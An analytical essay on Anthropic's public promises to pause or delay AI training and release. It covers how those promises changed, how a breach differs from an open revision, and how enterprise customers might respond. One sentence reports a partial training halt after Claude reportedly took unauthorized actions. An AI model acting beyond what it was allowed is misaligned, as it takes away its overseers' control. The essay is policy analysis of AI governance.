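# What Anthropic Would Lose by Breaking a Public Promise to Pause

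## What Anthropic has promised about pausing

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, so its charter sets a public purpose alongside profit. Dario Amodei, one of its founders, runs the company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

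The strongest Claude models are frontier models, meaning they are at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. Work on such a model begins with pretraining, the first, longest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. Further training then shapes how it behaves. After that, the developer uses the model inside the company, often for AI research, and usually sells access to it. A developer can stop at any of these points, and the choice of point matters a great deal. For instance, holding back a release does not in itself slow the training of the next model.

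Anthropic believes that frontier models could bring about a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Over three years it has made pause commitments, which are public promises to stop or delay training, using or releasing a model, under stated conditions or for a stated time. Because these commitments are voluntary, whether the company would keep one once it became expensive may depend on how much trust it would lose by breaking it. Estimating that loss requires knowing what the company promised, and the promises differ a good deal. The broadest is no longer in force, and those that remain are narrower than the word "pause" suggests.

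### The promise of 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy rested on "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help make a dangerous weapon, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

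Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. The ASL-3 rules for releasing a model mainly concern chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest means and expertise. To meet these rules, the company built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

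Under this scheme, if safeguards fell behind the models, Anthropic would stop training until they caught up. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise was unilateral, so it applied whatever other developers did, and it set no limit on how long a pause could last.

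The promise stood through version 2.2, of May 2025, but Anthropic kept adjusting what would set it off:

- In October 2024 it turned one of its tripwires, a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help, into a mere "checkpoint" that called for more testing.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below.
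- In May 2025, the month in which ASL-3 came into use, it took sophisticated insiders off the list of thieves against whom ASL-3 security had to protect.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some of them are good. But Anthropic also defined which safeguards counted as adequate, so it could weaken its promise to wait for them by changing the definition. The company found ASL-3 feasible at what it called reasonable cost, so by the time it withdrew the promise, it had not faced the harder case, in which safeguards would be very slow or impossible to build.

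### What version 3.0 put in its place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The central change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was to separate what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the demanding safety standards in its recommendations for the industry and wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

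Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's announcement also gave practical reasons for the change. Capability thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be beyond the reach of any single company. A report by the research institute RAND described its strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as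 "currently not possible". Anthropic said it preferred to rewrite the policy openly rather than define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy. People dispute whether the rewrite broke the 2023 promise or only revised it.

Anthropic replaced the old promise. It promised instead to publish safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and to issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report is a public assessment of the dangers from Anthropic's models, with some passages redacted. The remaining part of the pause commitment moved to Appendix A, which is about competitors and covers three situations.

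The first case is a clear lead, where Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The appendix also covers the case where Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or with such models on the way, can make strong arguments that those models are safe. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it can do so.

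In the remaining situation, a single rival has adopted a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to keep up in that case, but says it will not necessarily delay anything.

Appendix A does not require a delay in the most ordinary case, a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Amodei himself describes the industry as a close race, writing in his November 2026 essay that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Applying the commitments also requires knowledge of other companies' unreleased work, and Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

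### The policy as it stands

Anthropic has amended the new policy four times. The most relevant amendment to pausing is version 3.1, of 2 April 2026. After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the RSP does not require it. In the current text, the company goes a little further and writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Because this commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, a breach would be very hard to detect.

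Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. The policy requires Anthropic to publish any new version by the day it takes effect and to keep the current one on its website. A later version should therefore be easy to find, and none had been found as of 6 December 2026. The commitments in Appendix A are the same in version 3.4 as they were in February.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Under this wording, the Trust must be consulted but has no veto. Changes need only be published on the date they take effect, so Anthropic could withdraw a pause commitment and start the training run later the same day without violating the policy.

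The policy does make it harder to go ahead in one case. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for development to continue. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. A company that had decided not to pause in a race would probably make this argument, so it is sensible to require extra approval for it.

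Both scenarios in which Anthropic promises to delay depend on the phrase "highly capable", which the company defines by a threshold for automated AI research. It has reworked that threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. A footnote gives the example of models that would ordinarily improve by a factor of 9 in a year, counting both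 computing power and efficiency. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its S-1 (the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this finding on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

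By Anthropic's own account, it has reached the most alarming threshold in its policy, but the pause commitments attached to that threshold probably do not yet oblige it to delay anything. The finding may satisfy half of the condition about a clear lead, since a company that expects such acceleration can hardly deny that a highly capable model might be imminent. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, which Anthropic seems unlikely to have while OpenAI and Google are competing with it. The condition about careful competitors fails if even one of them cannot make a strong case for safety.

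### The offer of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals did the same in a way that outsiders could check. The part of Appendix A about careful competitors also sets a condition for rivals, but that condition is strong safety measures rather than a slowdown.

Anthropic did not write the offer into the RSP. Version 3.4 came out in July, and none of its five listed changes concerns a joint slowdown. So the board's amendment procedure does not protect the offer, and the company could presumably drop it just by announcing that it had. There is no sign that it has done so, or that the condition is any closer to being met. In late November Amodei was still asking for legislation to slow the whole field.

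Anthropic did partially halt training that summer, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The halt doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so again, but it does show that the company will sometimes stop training for a while when something has gone wrong.

### Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026

The newest promises come from an essay Amodei published eleven days after the stock market debut, as a sequel to his September call for the whole industry to slow AI development. The essay proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own, including giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

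In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Read literally, this is the widest pause commitment Anthropic has left, because it promises a full stop with no end date, whatever rivals do. It is also the vaguest, because the trigger is a belief held by the company's own leaders, who would have to conclude that the company's founding idea was wrong.

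#### The waiting period

The sequel also contains a more exact promise about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, in the extreme case without human involvement. Amodei wants a law barring developers from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency free to lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself will adopt a shorter version "as an experiment". For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

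The promise is clear about the two-week length of the pause but leaves Anthropic discretion over other terms. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier. It also decides what counts as capabilities research rather than safety research, which the promise does not restrict, and the two are often hard to tell apart. During the two weeks, Anthropic can still use older models for capabilities research, and the terms do not stop it from selling the new model or training another one. They also do not include an end date for the experiment or a measure of its success.

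Opinions vary on how much the experiment's 14-day wait is worth. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks that Anthropic should stop outright, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point of no return. He calculates that the wait would add 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he finds pitiful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favorable. His group, the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians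 from a model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the experiment is a small but real constraint, provided that Anthropic keeps to it for years.

#### The delay in pretraining

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. The company had decided that the next generation needed better security for the model's weights and better alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

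This delay had already begun when the public heard of it. Anthropic is still bound by its promise not to start before January and by whatever it has promised about an extension. Reports differ on the extension. ABC News reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also writes that it would wait longer if needed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes only that it could. Either way, Anthropic alone judges whether it is satisfied.

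Other research continues in the meantime, so Lifland estimates that this delay is much shorter than the waiting period. In his group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, which he thinks is slightly too low.

#### The hold on releases

Some coverage conflated the delay in pretraining with a different measure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a model, but the passage it quotes from Amodei describes a separate step with no fixed length. Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve the classifiers that detect misuse, because they were not good enough for more capable models. He also says the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.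 He describes this restriction in the past tense, as something the company had done rather than a promise.

#### The standing of the essay

All of these measures have less institutional backing than the RSP. They appear in an essay on Amodei's personal website, where he calls them steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until then, they have no board vote, changelog or yearly compliance review behind them, and Amodei could presumably end any of them with another essay. But they are much more specific than anything in Appendix A. An outsider with access to the company's records could determine whether pretraining began before January far more easily than whether Anthropic had "strongly considered" a pause.

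One way Amodei would have the government slow AI down is through legislation that blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Until February, Anthropic had promised to do something close to this on its own.

The table lists the pause commitments in date order. It leaves out the clause on copying a single rival's safeguard because Anthropic does not promise any delay in that clause.

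| Promise | Unilateral or conditional | Where it stands | Length | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training or deployment if safeguards lag (September 2023) | Unilateral | RSP, versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Open-ended | Withdrawn 24 February 2026 |
| Delay while clearly ahead, until risk is contained (February 2026) | Conditional on a significant lead | RSP, Appendix A | Open-ended; ends with the lead | In force, probably dormant |
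| Delay until precautions match those of careful rivals (February 2026) | Conditional on all relevant rivals | RSP, Appendix A | Open-ended | In force, probably dormant |
| "Strongly consider" pausing in other cases (April 2026) | Unilateral, but only to consider it | RSP, Appendix A | Open-ended | In force |
| Slow down if rivals verifiably do (June 2026) | Conditional on rivals | Public offer, not in the RSP | Open-ended | Not withdrawn; condition unmet |
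| Stop if safe AI proves impossible (November 2026) | Unilateral, on Anthropic's own judgment | Essay | Open-ended | In force |
| Waiting period before using a new frontier model for capabilities research (November 2026) | Unilateral | Essay | Fixed at 14 days per model; the experiment has no stated end | In force |
| Delay pretraining of the next model (November 2026) | Unilateral | Essay | At least six weeks, to January; extendable | In force |
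| Hold general release of new frontier models until classifiers improve (November 2026) | Unilateral | Essay | Open-ended | Apparently in force |

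## Telling a broken promise from a revised one

Anthropic would lose trust only with people who thought it had broken its word. When it dropped its 2023 promise in February 2026, some observers saw a broken commitment, while others saw an overdue change of policy. Only the first group had a reason to punish it. Anyone estimating the damage from breaking a pause commitment therefore has to decide what counts as breaking one.

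A breach is conduct that contradicts a promise still in force. In an open revision, the company publicly changes or withdraws the promise before acting against it. The February dispute is a good test of these terms because people on both sides argued in detail.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic described the RSP as a "living document" that it had always planned to change. In 2023 it hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Even a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biology was inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. Some governments had begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but overall governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that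 Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a fuller argument in a personal post. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devise this kind of policy. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He wanted to push developers to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and to create more agreement about the risks. He thinks these aims don't require an unbreakable promise, only one that a company would be embarrassed to fall short of.

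Some readers thought Karnofsky had changed his position, and he answered by pointing to his older writing. METR's post introducing the idea suggested that developers could leave themselves room to continue if careless rivals were racing ahead, provided they told their staff, their board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. In a later report, Karnofsky described companies as promising to delay their work "if needed", which sounds unconditional. But he also proposed an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models.

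Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted people's judgment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Because admitting that a model had reached that point would force a pause, the company had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not. He expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals hire and raise money.

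### The critics' case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Semafor reported that in February an Anthropic board member used the same image to describe what the new policy was meant to avoid.

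*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), collects much of the evidence. The best-known item is an old exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that those lines would never change.

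His colleague Drake Thomas also thinks critics took the exchange out of context, but he concedes that much of the first RSP and many employees' statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He says this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own.

Some people relied on the promise, but nobody has measured how many. The LessWrong commenter aysja wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. According to Thomas, an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more in recruiting, though the RSP "definitely played some role".

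Habryka also argues that if Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time, then a pause always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, so they had committed to nothing. This goes a bit too far, because a company that can cancel a promise still has to cancel it in public, and it may prefer to keep the promise when doing so is not too difficult. Karnofsky credits the RSP with getting many departments to cooperate on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and doubts they would have done so otherwise.

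But there is no comparable evidence for an expensive halt. Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the RSP would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero.

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promise.

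### What the old policy allowed

Both sides can find support in the text. Anthropic calls the RSP "a public commitment" at the start of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, and writes two sentences later that risk governance should be "iterative". Habryka accepts that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but Mowshowitz notes that version 1.0 set a much higher bar for changing commitments than the company eventually applied.

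The old policy also contained an escape clause, so the 2023 promise was more conditional than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces the clause's history. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version covered any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

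I doubt that this clause can justify what Anthropic did in February. The company replaced the policy that contained the clause instead of invoking it. The new policy also lets Anthropic cross the line first, whereas the old one required a rival to have crossed it already. Karnofsky's older writing shows that he has been consistent, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, and he now wishes the first RSP had given less of an impression of unilateral commitment.

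Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They had never thought a pause likely. They would rather Anthropic openly withdraw the promise than keep it and not follow it, or use the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk. Still, they fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding.

Mowshowitz is harsher. He concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people relied on, and that admitting it does not spare the company the consequences. He still thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thinks was much better than breaking the promise silently.

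### Four questions

The dispute suggests four questions to ask about any apparent breach:

1. Was the promise in force when the company acted?
2. Did the company announce the change before it acted?
3. Did the text allow the change?
4. Did people rely on the promise, and did the company encourage them to?

Whether an act is a breach or an open revision depends on force and timing. The promise's text and people's reliance on it mostly affect how much they will resent the act. Permission to revise is a weak defense on its own, because nearly every such promise includes it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and intentions to update the policy among the features companies' policies share.

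By this test, the February 2026 change was an open revision. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which safeguards would have been hardest to build. But Mowshowitz suspects that the company was already relying on its own judgment rather than fixed rules when it released Claude Opus 4.6, shortly before the rewrite. If so, it changed some of its conduct before announcing the change.

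The other complication is that staff knew the promise might be replaced long before the public did. Thomas says discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible inside the company as early as January 2025. In May of that year Anthropic published version 2.2, which still called the RSP a public commitment. This does not prove bad faith, because the board approved the rewrite only shortly before the announcement. But the public relied on the promise for more than a year while staff were discussing how to replace it.

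How much people rely on a promise also depends on whether they believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever put any faith in the RSP, but he hadn't, so Anthropic had none of his trust to lose. After February, Habryka and Mowshowitz argued that the company should say it "intends" to do things rather than that it has "committed" to them. People who read Anthropic's newer promises that way will be less shocked if it breaks one.

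Others have gone back to the word "commit." Amodei had called the 14-day waiting period an experiment, but two days after his November essay, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) said that Anthropic "has committed" to it.

### Three ways to get around the waiting period

The table applies the four questions to February and to three hypothetical steps Anthropic could take on the waiting period. There is no sign that the company plans any of them.

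| Act | In force? | Announced first? | Allowed by the text? | Reliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the 2023 promise | Until 24 February 2026 | Yes, with some doubt | Yes | Considerable among safety researchers | Open revision |
| Using a new model for capabilities research on day 10 | Yes | No | No | Small so far | Breach |
| Cutting the wait to 7 days by announcement | Until the announcement | Yes | Probably | Small so far | Open revision |
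| Redefining which models "advance the frontier" | Yes | Depends | Unclear, since the term has no definition | Small so far | Depends on timing and publicity |

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a frontier model, and ten days later its researchers use the model to design its successor. This would break the promise, because calling the wait an experiment lets the company end it but not ignore it while the experiment is running. If Anthropic also didn't disclose this, it would be a quiet breach, and the company would lose no trust until someone found out.

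Anthropic's most likely defense would be about when the 14 days began. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning follows pretraining and teaches a model to do things like write code and solve science problems. Amodei promised to wait 14 days "after training" a model, and most readers would start counting after both stages. If Anthropic started counting at the end of pretraining, much of the wait could pass before the model was finished. An assessor should ask the company which date it uses, preferably before the next model exists.

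Announcing a cut in the wait from 14 days to seven would be an open revision, and in some ways easier to defend than February's, because people expect experiments to change. But it would go against what Amodei led people to expect. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports him saying that the number of days might increase over time. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because research carries on with the best older model. Halving the wait would perhaps halve that delay.

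Whether a change counts as a breach depends a good deal on when Anthropic announces it. If Anthropic shortened the wait months before its next frontier model, few people would call it a breach. If it announced the change on the eighth day after training such a model and put the model to work that afternoon, most people would probably call it a breach, even though the announcement came first. I think they would be right, because the company would have dropped the rule at the moment it first had an effect.

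**A new definition.** This case is the hardest of the three to judge because Amodei did not define which models advance the frontier, and the answer can depend on the measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

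Anthropic could skip the wait by choosing loss as its measure of the frontier. Suppose a new model has the same loss as the last one but writes far better code, because Anthropic gave it much more reinforcement learning. The model would clearly advance the frontier in what it can do for AI research, but it would not count as an advance if judged by loss.

Anthropic has a record of publishing such changes to its formal policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on changes to the RSP that includes two updated thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has since completed or meaningfully modified. There is no such record for the terms of the essay.

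If Anthropic published a definition of "advancing the frontier" before training the next model, that would be an open revision, or merely a clarification. If staff privately settled on a narrower definition after seeing what the model could do, I would count it as a breach, though the company could deny it. One check is how Anthropic advertises the model. If it skipped the promised pause for a model it sold as its most capable yet, hardly anyone would accept that the model did not advance the frontier.

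### Whether California law covers the essay

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage those risks.

This law's duty to follow a framework probably does not cover a promise made in an essay. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund say it published to meet its statutory obligations. Amodei's essay has no such formal standing. Using a new model on day 10 would therefore probably not be unlawful in itself, but falsely telling the public that the company had waited the full 14 days might break the rule on misleading statements. If Anthropic wrote the waiting period into its compliance framework, it would be legally required to observe it for as long as the text stood, so an assessor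 should check each new version of the framework for the waiting period.

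## Enterprise customers who buy on trust

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, so they could punish a breach more heavily than anyone else if they cared about it. Anthropic thinks they might, and warns in its prospectus that it could lose enterprise customers if its reputation for safety weakened. It gives a similar warning about its dispute with the Pentagon, which it says could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Customers might delay or abandon purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

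These warnings are weak evidence, because a company lists risks in a prospectus largely so that investors cannot later sue it for hiding them. Its lawyers have more reason to mention a risk than to estimate its size. Anthropic's filing mentions many risks, including human extinction, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that such a long text contains little about the risks to everyone else. An outsider can conclude that Anthropic finds a link between its safety reputation and its sales plausible, but not whether that link is worth 1% of revenue or 30%.

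### The business at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Citing the amended prospectus, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October.

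These totals slightly overstate what Anthropic keeps. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and then records the cloud company's share as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Nearly half of the revenue in the first six months of the year came through those three marketplaces. If one of those customers left, Anthropic would lose less than the full price the customer had been paying.

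About 11,900 customers each spent $100,000 or more with Anthropic in the twelve months to September. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, with the rest coming from some 40 million smaller customers. About 250 customers spent more than $10 million each. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but this is less than 0.1% of these companies' total expenses (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). For an expense that small, technology and purchasing departments probably choose the supplier more often than a board that worries about the company's public image does.

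The most striking figure in Anthropic's prospectus is its net revenue retention, which was about 900% on 30 September. For every $1 million that customers were spending a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $9 million. Companies usually calculate the figure by dividing what customers from a year ago spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. At 100%, growth among those who stayed exactly makes up for the losses.

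That is extraordinary growth, but the measure is nearly useless for detecting a protest. If customers responsible for a tenth of last year's spending had all left, the others could have produced the same 900% by multiplying their spending by ten instead of nine.

Anthropic depends on a few buyers more than these totals suggest. Its five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%. Sacra notes that all other customers supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21% for the top five, an average of about 4%, or $700 million, each. The dependence seemed worse in August 2025, when VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* described how much revenue depended on two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, whose owners could easily change supplier.

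Customers can still leave quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage charges, which a customer can cut from one day to the next, and 21% came from subscriptions. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in during the previous three months. Many companies use OpenAI's models alongside Claude and move work between them as new versions appear.

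So customers who wanted to punish Anthropic would not have to wait for a contract to expire. Some have already moved business elsewhere for other reasons. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product.

### Trust in the product and trust in public promises

A customer may trust Anthropic to supply a product that is secure, works reliably and keeps data confidential. It may also trust Anthropic to keep promises made for the public's benefit, such as the 14-day waiting period. These two kinds of trust are easy to confuse because people use the word "safety" for both. A survey in which buyers ranked "trust" among their reasons for choosing a supplier would not distinguish them either, since a bank's security officer who ranked it highly might be thinking of encryption keys.

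The difference matters because the customer bears the loss in only one case. If Anthropic leaked a bank's documents, the bank would have to answer to its clients and regulators. If Anthropic started using a new model on day 10, the bank would lose nothing it could measure and might get a better model sooner.

A dispute over data in the summer of 2026 is good evidence of what business customers insist on. With Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule overrode earlier agreements under which it had kept nothing, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic did this for safety, because a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, and automated checks will miss the pattern if the company deletes each conversation immediately.

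Customers objected. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the terms. By early September Anthropic had conceded the main point. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that it had designed with more than 100 customers, after conversations with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

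In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Under the new system, customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data for signs of serious misuse, but it sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Eligible customers got their old terms back until the system was ready, as TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* also reported.

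Anthropic overrode a promise to its customers, then restored the old terms for many of them within about three months. No pause commitment has had such effective defenders. But these customers used their power against a safeguard. They put confidentiality first, though they were hardly hostile to safety. Anthropic writes that they generally understood why it wanted the data, and many of them operate under rules that limit who may see it. The redesign may also have weakened the safeguard in one respect, because it sends warnings to the customer. That works well when a thief has stolen the customer's password, but less well when the customer is the one misusing the model.

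This is Anthropic's own account, with testimonials from satisfied customers, but it includes a revealing remark from an unnamed partner: "scaling responsibly also comes down to architecture, not just policy commitments". A company that controls the encryption keys does not have to take Anthropic's word for much, but it has no comparable control over whether Anthropic pauses.

Anthropic uses trust to sell Claude. After OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial promising to keep Claude ad-free. But that promise was to Claude's users, who would notice immediately if Anthropic broke it.

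### What misconduct has cost other companies

Economists have tried to measure how much a company loses when its misconduct comes to light. They take the fall in its share price around the news, adjust for market-wide movements, and subtract losses with other explanations, such as expected fines. They attribute the rest to damaged reputation, which leads customers, suppliers and lenders to avoid the company or deal with it on worse terms.

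Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to companies that had published false accounts. They followed all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began for such conduct from 1978 to 2002, tracking the cases until late 2005. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out.

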